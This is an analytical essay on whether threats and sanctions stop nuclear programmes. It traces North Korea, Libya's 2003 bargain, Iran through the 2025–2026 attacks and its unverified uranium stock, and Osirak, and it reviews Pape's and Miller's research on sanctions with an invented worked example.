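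Russia's economic help is harder to measure. A Russian industry official put open trade with North Korea at only $34 million in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Effect of North Korea-Russia 'Comprehensive Cooperation'*. That is little more than 1 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade. But the South Korean trade statistics leave out arms sales, as Sokolin notes in *North Korea's economic dependence on China reached new heights in 2023*. North Korea's economy has grown by about 3 per cent in each of the past three years, and The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean Economy Sees 3% Growth* links this to cooperation with Russia.

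The commander of US forces in Korea said in April 2025 that Russia was also sharing more space, nuclear and missile technology, according to Portal Obronny's *Korea Północna staje się globalną potęgą nuklearną*. If so, Russia has gone from restricting the programme to assisting it. Russian support probably weakens China's leverage, since North Korea can now get at least some oil, food and weapons from Russia.

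### Libya's bargain of December 2003

Muammar Gaddafi, who seized power in Libya in 1969, wanted nuclear weapons for most of his rule but had little success. His government also supported terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The UN imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 for refusing to hand over two suspects in the bombing. Russia voted in favor and China abstained. The sanctions restricted flights, arms and some oil equipment, but Libya could still sell its oil.

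Gaddafi gave up the suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. US sanctions remained and kept American companies and technology out of Libya's ageing oilfields. Meanwhile, Libya was buying centrifuges from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist behind the Kahuta plant. The network also supplied Libya with a bomb design.

In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that Gaddafi was willing to discuss his weapons. Months of secret talks followed. In October the United States and its partners had a ship called the *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where they found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

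American aircraft flew the bomb design and about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment out of Libya in January 2004, and a ship later collected much more. Libya also agreed to destroy about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. Inspectors found no sign that it had enriched any uranium. Much of the centrifuge equipment had never been assembled, and Libya had bought nearly all of it abroad, so giving it up was far easier than dismantling an industry like North Korea's.

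The American promise was vaguer than Libya's. Bush said that leaders who abandoned such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States. He lifted most US sanctions in 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. He gave no public guarantee that the United States would never attack Libya or that it would protect Gaddafi from his own people.

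### Why Gaddafi agreed

Vice President Dick Cheney credited the Iraq war and pointed out that Gaddafi's announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The capture can't have been the cause, because the talks had already been going on for nine months. The prospect of the invasion is a more plausible cause, since Libya made its first approach just before the invasion began.

Others think Gaddafi had made up his mind earlier. Martin Indyk, who took part in secret talks with Libya in 1999, said that Libyan envoys offered at those talks to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and open their facilities to inspection. The Clinton administration gave priority to resolving the Lockerbie bombing case. Flynt Leverett, who worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, argued that the deciding factor was an explicit offer to lift US sanctions once Libya had dealt with Lockerbie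 and its weapons.

Libya kept buying centrifuges from the Khan network after 1999, which is a problem for this second view. Gaddafi may have wanted both normal relations and a nuclear programme for as long as he could have them together. The invasion of Iraq and the discovery of the cargo made the programme look dangerous to keep, and the American offer made it worth giving up. I would guess that he wanted a deal because of sanctions and the offer, and that force led him to take it in 2003.

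*Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons* (Alexander, 2012) reaches a compatible conclusion from Libya, Iraq and South Africa. It finds that sanctions can help stop weapons programmes, that security assurances make sanctions more useful, and that threats of regime change undermine them. All three countries disarmed, however, so the study can't show how often the same approach fails.

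### Gaddafi's fall and what North Korea said about it

Gaddafi soon felt that he had received too little in return. In late 2009 he delayed the last shipment of highly enriched uranium from an old research reactor by about a month, and his son complained to American diplomats that Libya had not received the weapons and cooperation it expected.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining, and NATO bombed his army. Rebels killed him in October. From another dictator's point of view, Gaddafi had given up his weapons to the governments that later helped to overthrow him, even though the United States had not disarmed Libya in 2003 in order to attack it later and the uprising had nothing to do with the nuclear programme.

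Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which the Americans had used sweet words to disarm the country before attacking it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media again cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

In April 2018, before the Singapore summit, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea, meaning a quick and complete handover. Trump and Vice President Mike Pence then spoke as if the model were Gaddafi's overthrow, and warned that Kim could meet the same end if he did not make a deal. This turned the Americans' best example of a kept bargain into a threat. A North Korean vice foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, called Pence a "political dummy", and Trump briefly cancelled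 the summit.

### Did pressure harden North Korea?

The claim that pressure hardened North Korea is stronger than the claim that the threats did not work. It means that North Korea wanted the bomb more, or built it faster, than it would have if left alone. The best evidence comes from 2002 and 2003, when North Korea ended an eight-year freeze within weeks of losing its oil, and its chief negotiator cited the fate of the Taliban as a reason. After the invasion of Iraq, it stopped hiding its ambitions. In January 2004 it let Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, hold a jar of plutonium so that he would tell Washington about it.

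But a government that had always intended to build a bomb would probably also have restarted its reactor once the oil stopped, because it no longer had any reward for waiting. North Korea's statements don't establish its motive either, since a government that wanted nuclear weapons anyway would have every reason to blame American hostility. Historians also have no internal records from Pyongyang like the papers that record the arguments over South Korea.

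The revised constitution raises the same difficulty. Bulin, in *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, suggests that the rules on who may launch nuclear weapons were a response to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February. Those events may have persuaded Kim to give such rules more prominence, but the 2022 law already called for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacked the command system.

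There is a good case that North Korea would have built the bomb regardless. It began training nuclear scientists in the 1950s and carried out explosive experiments useful for a plutonium bomb in the 1980s, long before anyone imposed sanctions over its nuclear work. It also explored enrichment during the Agreed Framework, when American pressure was comparatively light. Fear of the United States was an early motive, because the Americans had threatened to use nuclear weapons in the Korean War and later kept some in South Korea. But that fear came from the military rivalry, not from demands to disarm.

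Hecker and Serbin take a position between these two. They think each of the Kims pursued both diplomacy and weapons in case either failed, and that a permanent arsenal was "not necessarily preordained". The Arms Control Association's review of their book, *Hinge Points*, notes that this view assumes the right incentives could have produced cooperation. Nobody can test that assumption now, but it is easier to show that the freeze limited the arsenal. Hecker calculated in 2010 that North Korea could have had a hundred or more weapons by then if it had finished its larger reactors, but it had material for only four to eight.

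Pressure also came shortly before some of North Korea's more cooperative periods, including the Agreed Framework and the 2018 test moratorium. In both cases the United States made offers as well as threats, and North Korea may have been responding to the offers. Still, these episodes are hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure always hardened its position.

Libya's fate cannot explain why North Korea built the bomb. North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006, five months after the United States announced that it was restoring full relations with Libya and held Libya up as an example for the North to follow. Gaddafi's death may well have made the Kims less willing to disarm, but Kim Jong Un took power only two months later, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a new leader. Kim went to Singapore in 2018 despite American threats that invoked Libya, and in Hanoi he was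 still prepared to trade Yongbyon for sanctions relief. Libya's example seems to have discouraged him from giving up everything first and trusting the Americans to reward him later, but it did not stop him from bargaining over part of the programme.

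## Iran, 2002–2026

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Iran's interest in nuclear weapons went back further. Ayatollah Khomeini stopped the Shah's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution, but his government revived it in the mid-1980s, when Iraq was attacking Iran with missiles and chemical weapons. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* (Zimmt 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites a letter to Khomeini from Mohsen Rezaei, the wartime commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Rezaei wrote that Iran could not win within five years unless the Guards got the resources they needed, including the capability to make nuclear weapons.

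Iran first wanted the option of a bomb before anyone had imposed sanctions over its nuclear work, so those sanctions can't have been the reason.

### The halt of 2003

In December 2007 the US government published the main findings of a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of its intelligence agencies. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They meant that Iran had stopped weapon design and secret enrichment, though it kept its declared enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Newsday (2025), the IAEA also says that Iran had an organised bomb programme until 2003.

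The estimate attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret work. American troops had also just overthrown the governments of two neighbours, Afghanistan and Iraq, and it is hard to say how much each factor mattered. On 18 December 2003 Iran signed the Additional Protocol, one day before Libya announced that it would disarm. Libya handed over its equipment, but Iran only suspended enrichment, under agreements with Britain, France and Germany. It resumed enrichment in early 2006 and stopped applying the protocol.

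### Sanctions and the 2015 agreement

The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's programme between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching. In April 2006 it enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent with 164 centrifuges. In February 2010 it began enriching to 20 per cent. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and held more than 7,000 kilograms of uranium gas enriched up to 5 per cent, plus nearly 200 kilograms enriched up to 20 per cent.

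In June 2010 all five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia and China, voted to tighten UN sanctions on Iran. The United States then threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank, and in July 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The United States had almost no trade with Iran to cut off, so it relied on other countries' need for American banks.

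In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to get the sanctions lifted. The United States had also softened its demand. The Bush administration had insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but in secret talks in Oman, President Obama's diplomats indicated that they could accept a limited programme under inspection. An interim deal followed that November.

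In July 2015 Iran reached the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. For the same period it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and would not enrich at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. It also removed the core of the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium, and resumed applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016.

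Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. If Iran cheated, any of them could restore the UN sanctions through the snapback procedure, which Russia and China could not veto.

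Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, approved this deal even though he distrusted those offering it. In early 2014 his website had published a picture of nine matchsticks, each representing a complaint it expected the West to raise if the nuclear issue were resolved. He also said that Gaddafi's fate proved Iran right to refuse Western offers, which he compared to a lollipop. His acceptance suggests that a ruler who expects his enemies to seek his overthrow may still accept limits in exchange for sanctions relief, at least if his country can keep most of its nuclear expertise and some of its facilities. Critics in Washington objected to Iran keeping these and to the limits' expiry dates.

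### From American withdrawal to 60 per cent

President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits. He restored American sanctions and threatened penalties for countries that bought Iranian oil. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, issued twelve demands, which also covered missiles and Iran's support for armed groups. Khamenei could reasonably have seen this as confirmation of his view that nuclear concessions would lead to further demands.

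Iran stayed within the limits for about a year. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium, then the cap on enrichment level. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had run the pre-2003 weapons programme. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which began in January 2021. In February Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent.

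The Biden administration tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again, and Biden had no legal means to bind his successors.

In November 2024 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran had accepted his request to stop adding to its stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, and that inspectors had seen preparations to stop at Fordow. Kıbrıs Manşet's *UAEA, İran'ın Yüzde 60 Zenginleştirilmiş Uranyum Stokunu Artırmama Talebini Kabul Ettiğini Bildirdi* reports that he described the commitment as unconditional but would not predict what Iran would do if the IAEA's board voted to censure it. The board censured Iran that week, and Iran increased production. Its 60 per cent stock grew from about 182 kilograms in late October 2024 to about 409 kilograms in mid-May 2025. Iran may have offered the freeze only to avoid the vote,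 but the board gave up a chance to find out when it voted for censure.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

The second Trump administration held five rounds of talks with Iran in 2025. They stalled mainly over whether Iran could enrich uranium on its own soil, according to Geo News' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*. On 12 June the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The fighting ended on 24 June.

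The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock, for the day the attacks began. Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly fifty times the 2015 limit. Most was enriched to 5 per cent or below, but 184.1 kilograms were enriched to up to 20 per cent and 440.9 kilograms to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60 per cent material. Zimmt estimates that Iran could have enriched its stock to weapons grade in under two weeks and was probably a few months from a first weapon.

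The bombs damaged all three of Iran's working enrichment plants. Iran says it has not enriched uranium since, and Grossi agreed in an October 2025 interview carried by The Durango Herald that it was not actively doing so. But the uranium it had enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

The inspectors left by the end of June because of the danger, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for bringing the inspectors back. Later that month Britain, France and Germany completed the snapback procedure, and the UN sanctions returned. Araghchi had threatened to end cooperation if that happened. In October the secretary of Iran's security council, Ali Larijani, said Iran had cancelled the Cairo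 agreement, as JNS reported. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA board passed another resolution demanding information.

Russia and China had voted for the 2010 sanctions but did not accept their reimposition. According to a United Nations transcript, China's representative told the Security Council that the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025, and that this ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. The snapback procedure allowed sanctions to return without the risk of a veto, but it had no way to make Russia or China enforce them.

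### The war of 2026

By February 2026 the United States had gathered a large fleet near Iran, whose government faced discontent after nationwide protests. In talks in Geneva, American negotiators demanded that Iran dismantle Fordow, Natanz and its plants at Isfahan, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. According to four unnamed Iranian officials cited in i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, Iran planned to offer to suspend most nuclear work for three to five years, then enrich only to 1.5 per cent for medical research within a regional consortium. It would also dilute its highly enriched uranium in stages, with inspectors checking each one.

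On 26 February the Omani mediator said the talks had made "significant progress" and would continue in Vienna the following week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, the second time in nine months that an attack had interrupted negotiations.

Ali Khamenei was killed on the first day of the war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. In the following weeks the IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Iran took control of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports.

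A temporary ceasefire began in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final agreement. According to a Persian version of the IAEA's report of 13 November, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the final agreement would settle what happened to the uranium stock, including by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. But Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

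If the officials' account of Iran's February plan is accurate, Iran was ready before the war to offer most of the uranium concessions in the memorandum.

Fighting continued at a lower level. Asharq Al-Awsat's *خصوم نتنياهو يتحركون لإلغاء تشريعاته بعد فوزهم برئاسة «الكنيست»* (2026) relayed a November NBC report that American forces were still attacking Iranian targets and that Iran was responding almost daily, mostly without either side announcing it. The war was also reducing Trump's support at home. After Democrats won control of Congress that month, Vice President JD Vance blamed the war's unpopularity. Schelling's warning that a coercer must choose pressure it can bear to keep up seems relevant, because closing the strait let Iran apply pressure too.

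Qatar tried to arrange an exchange in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift the blockade. The Trump administration now wanted nuclear concessions at the start, whereas the June memorandum had left them for later (Al-Monitor, *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges*, 2026). In early November Iranian officials were reportedly studying nuclear proposals from the mediators. But on 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, the security council's new secretary, repeated that no enriched uranium would leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Rezaei had written to Khomeini about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. On 15 November the foreign ministry denied holding any recent nuclear talks or planning to reduce enrichment (Sputnik, *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026).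 By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium stock, and the mediators warned that they could not rule out renewed war (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

### The missing uranium

By late November 2026, the IAEA had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than 17 months, though it aims to check such material every month. Since the war began, its inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

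Diplomats believe that Iran stored most of the 60 per cent uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. Grossi told reporters in April that his inspectors had sealed about 440 kilograms on their last visit and needed to see whether it was still there, according to UN News (2026). Satellite pictures from early 2026 showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance, and the vehicles could have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or protecting the entrance against another attack. On the day the first attacks began, Araghchi had written that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025), but he did not explain what the measures were.

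Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the June 2025 attacks. The IAEA has never inspected it and does not know exactly where it is. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost access to the workshops in 2021. Zimmt thinks at least several hundred advanced centrifuges survive. That could be enough for a small secret plant to finish enriching the 60 per cent uranium.

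In November, Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Grossi replies that a country cannot suspend its inspection agreement on its own, and that his staff already work near the front line in Ukraine. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يدق ناقوس الخطر بشأن نووي إيران*, he says that Iran won't even tell him whether the attacks changed its stock of enriched uranium or made it unreachable.

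Iran may also have a military reason for keeping quiet, because a precise inventory would help the United States choose targets. The threat of attack therefore makes it harder to get the information that might make an attack unnecessary.

### Iranian doctrine after Khamenei

For decades Khamenei wanted Iran to be able to build a bomb quickly, but not to build one. He thought this would deter enemies at less risk than an actual weapon, and he issued a religious ruling against nuclear arms. Taiwan's leaders had a similar plan in the 1980s but relied on secrecy, whereas Iran's enemies could see most of its enrichment.

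The attack of June 2025 discredited this policy among many Iranian officials. In September, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons. In October, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on television that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. After the 2026 attack, the lawmaker Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of having a bomb and might as well finish one.

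Other hardliners disagree. In November 2025 Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, argued in an article that Iran did not need a bomb, citing ten attacks on nuclear-armed states. Zimmt points out that some of these examples are weak, since the attacks on the United States hit its forces abroad, and that a bomb might still prevent an attack that threatened the regime's survival. Other Iranian writers worry that spies would discover any move towards a weapon and that Iran would be bombed again before it finished.

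The 2026 war also gave opponents of a bomb a new argument. Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Iran had used its control of the strait to raise the cost of the war for the whole world, which its nuclear programme had failed to do.

Zimmt finds the debate unresolved. He notes that officials who argue against a bomb may be hiding an intention to build one. Those who call for one may be trying to frighten the United States into concessions. Mojtaba Khamenei may not share his father's caution, and he has more reason to feel personally threatened, since Israel's defence minister has talked of killing him.

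No government or agency has publicly shown that Iran has decided to build a nuclear weapon. Arab News quoted Grossi as saying that Iran ["is not and was not" developing one]. He must have been referring to recent years, given his agency's findings about the period before 2003.

Zimmt recommends that Israel and the United States convince Iran's leaders that building a bomb would endanger the regime itself. Iran had not built one, however, when it was attacked in 2025 and 2026. Washington may have considered enriching uranium to 60 per cent and evading inspectors provocation enough, but Iran's leaders now have less reason to believe that they will be safer without a bomb.

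### What happened after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French and IAEA inspectors watched it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme with far more staff and money, based on enriching uranium. Enrichment was slower and harder, but by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

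Saddam may have wanted a bomb in any case. The historians Hal Brands and David Palkki found captured Iraqi records from before the attack in which he discussed how nuclear weapons could help the Arabs fight a war against Israel. So the strike may have added urgency and resources to an existing ambition. Iraq still needed nearly ten years and a much larger programme to get close to a bomb, so the strike probably delayed it too.

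Iran in 2025 was much closer to a bomb than Iraq was in 1981, with trained enrichment engineers and a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. If Iran responded as Iraq did, by pursuing a bomb in secret, it would have less left to do. But Iraq's enemies largely missed its programme until after the Gulf War, while Israeli and American intelligence has penetrated Iran's deeply. The United States and Israel have also shown they will attack more than once.

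### Did pressure harden Iran?

The evidence that pressure hardened Iran's position is stronger than it is for North Korea. Iran kept to the 2015 limits while it had sanctions relief and for about a year after losing it, then exceeded them step by step. The law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent followed an assassination, enrichment to 60 per cent followed sabotage, and the end of the Cairo agreement followed the return of sanctions and another IAEA resolution. Iran may have prepared some of these steps in advance and used the events as an excuse. It may also have been stockpiling enriched uranium to trade away, as it did in 2015. Even so, it is hard to see why Iran would have left a deal it was still benefiting from.

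Yet Iran also halted its weapons programme in 2003 and shipped out most of its uranium in 2015, both times under heavy pressure. The 2015 deal offered sanctions relief and let Iran keep enriching. From 2006 to 2012 Iran had faced sanctions and a demand to stop enrichment entirely, and its nuclear programme grew. After 2018 it faced sanctions again, although it had complied with the deal. Pauly's argument about assurance fits this record well, because pressure seems to have backfired mainly when Iran's leaders saw no way to end it by complying. Other changes may also help explain why Iran agreed in 2015, since sanctions were much heavier in 2012 than in 2006 and Iran had a new president by the time of the deal.

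Shamkhani's regret is evidence of what some officials learned from the attacks, but it does not show that Iran has changed its policy. Before June 2025 Khamenei held back from building a bomb, probably because he feared war with Israel and the United States. Threats may therefore have deterred Iran from building a bomb for years, although they did not stop enrichment. The attacks removed much of Iran's ability to enrich, but they also killed Khamenei, who had chosen restraint.

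It is too early to tell which effect will matter more. If inspectors eventually find the 440.9 kilograms still under seal at Isfahan, that would be good evidence that Iran held back even while under attack. If some of it is missing, the strikes may have set off the kind of secret programme that Iraq began after 1981.

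## What scholars found about when threats work, 1997–2026

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape made the best-known case that economic pressure rarely changes what governments do. Researchers relied on a data set of 115 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 1990, whose compilers counted 40 as successes. Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all the episodes. He attributed 18 to military force, used or threatened, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had given way. The remaining nine were trade disputes or too unclear to judge.

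Pape thought nationalism explained much of this. People will put up with a good deal of hardship rather than give up what they see as their country's interests, and a government can often shift the hardship onto groups with little political power.

He set a demanding standard, crediting sanctions with a concession only when no other explanation was more credible. Libya's disarmament would probably fail it, since the invasion of Iraq came during the same months as the offer to lift sanctions. But even under a looser standard, a more serious problem would remain, because a list of sanctions episodes includes only governments that provoked sanctions and leaves out any that held back for fear of them.

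### Counting the programmes that never started

Nicholas Miller tried to measure that missing group in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 to see which pursued nuclear weapons, and compiled a separate list of American sanctions against such programmes. His measure of dependence covers trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. A dependent country has more to lose from a break with the United States, and Miller thinks it is also more receptive to norms that the United States promotes.

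Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's Nicholas Miller. His analysis separates the years before and after 1976, when Congress began passing laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In his doctoral thesis (2014), Miller attributes most of the decline in new programmes to this deterrent effect.

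Sanctions did much worse against programmes that were already running. Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* found that they succeeded in three of 22 cases (about 14 per cent), according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002 onwards.

A government that starts a programme despite a credible threat has presumably already decided that it can bear the punishment. Miller therefore expects sanctions to stop a running programme only if the target thought them unlikely or they do more damage than it expected. He places South Korea and Taiwan in the first group because both started their programmes before the sanctions laws of the 1970s. Sanctions may do more damage than expected if, for example, many countries join in, and this is how Miller explains the concessions made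 by Iraq and, for a time, Iran.

South Korea fits the first pattern, though Congress did not need a new law to influence the outcome. Park Chung-hee cancelled the French plant in January 1976, months before the Symington Amendment passed. He more likely believed the threat because a House subcommittee could block the loan for his reactor.

Nuclear technology can also create dependence. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Many analysts have worried that nuclear power stations bring a country much closer to a bomb, because they give it trained engineers, reactors that make plutonium and a peaceful excuse for buying more equipment.

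He suggests that two political effects offset the technical advantage. Buying reactors exposes a country to more scrutiny, since foreign firms make regular deliveries, inspectors visit, and intelligence agencies know which sites and scientists to watch. It also makes sanctions more damaging, because the country needs to keep its reactors running, as South Korea did with Kori-1.

### The selection effect in invented numbers

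Miller's two findings are consistent because of a selection effect. The states most sensitive to a threat never appear among those punished, so looking only at punished states gives a distorted view of how well threats work. Fuhrmann compares this to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets police write, without asking how many drivers slowed down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 states are interested in nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on the United States and five are insulated from it. The threat of sanctions is credible, so 14 of the dependent states never start a weapons program. The other dependent state misjudges the threat and starts one, and the five insulated states start programs too. The United States sanctions all six, and only the dependent state stops.

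Fifteen of the 20 states interested in nuclear weapons have been kept from getting them. But sanctions succeeded only one time in six (17 per cent), so someone who studied only the sanctions might conclude that they hardly work.

Before anyone took the threat seriously, the same 20 states would all have started programmes, and the United States would have sanctioned them all. The 15 dependent states would then have realised their mistake and stopped. Sanctions would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time, although the same five states would still have ended up with bombs. The visible success rate can therefore fall from 75 to 17 per cent only because governments have begun to believe the threat.

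The example also shows how easy it is to give sanctions too much credit. If nine of the 14 states that never started would have dropped the idea anyway, because a bomb was too expensive or would have alarmed a neighbour, then the threat stopped six states instead of 15. Nobody can observe how many governments would have gone ahead without the threat. Miller infers the number from how dependent states behaved once the threat became credible, so his result depends heavily on nothing else having changed their behaviour in those years.

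### What else changed in the 1970s

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and Fuhrmann suspects that it caused some of the effect Miller finds after 1976. Miller controls for whether each country had ratified the treaty, and he finds that ratification and dependence both reduce the odds of pursuing a bomb. But the treaty may have influenced even countries that stayed out, for example by making it easier to justify punishing them.

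Miller replies that the treaty did not achieve much on its own. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976. This is useful evidence, though six years is a short time to judge a treaty that many important countries had not yet ratified.

Supplier governments also began to restrict sales of nuclear equipment in the mid-1970s through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of American threats. Miller answers that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several countries without that alignment have. Export controls applied to both groups, so they can't easily explain the difference.

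Jayita Sarkar, a historian, doubts that the United States had as much power over its allies as Miller assumes. Its economy was in trouble in the 1970s, and it needed West Germany, France and Japan to help manage the world economy. She also lists occasions when presidents declined to enforce the policy, including Carter's fuel shipments to India and American tolerance of Pakistan's programme during the Afghan war.

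Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but argues that the United States eventually restrained its European allies. They exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan, but he finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer afterward. Sarkar's criticism seems stronger for West Germany and Japan, which could retaliate against the United States, than for South Korea or Taiwan.

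Andrew Coe offers a different explanation for the pattern. He and Jane Vaynman have argued that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep nuclear weapons from their own allies as well as each other's, because both would have lost influence if bombs spread. Soviet cooperation could have made American threats more effective, since an ally that fell out with Washington could not expect nuclear help from Moscow. But this cooperation explains less well why the most dependent American allies changed their behaviour after 1976 in particular.

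Macdonald's most awkward objection is that Miller usually judges a threat's credibility by whether the target obeyed. Taiwan may have believed American threats all along but continued its nuclear work because it expected the United States to abandon it anyway, or thought it could keep the work secret. Miller agrees that he needed more evidence from inside the target governments, much of which remains classified.

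### Why a credible threat may fail

A government can believe a threat completely and still refuse, if it expects to suffer after giving in. A simple inequality shows how the two fears combine. It is only an illustration, made up for the purpose, and none of these scholars uses it. A state complies when

*pL* > *V* + (1 − *q*)*E*

Here *p* is the chance that the coercer carries out its threat if the state refuses, and *L* is how much the state would then lose. *V* is what the project is worth to the state's rulers. *q* is the chance, in their view, that the coercer keeps its promise, and *E* is what they would lose if it broke that promise after they had complied. Refusing gives them *V* minus an expected loss of *pL*. They comply when that looks worse than giving up the project and accepting an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*E*.

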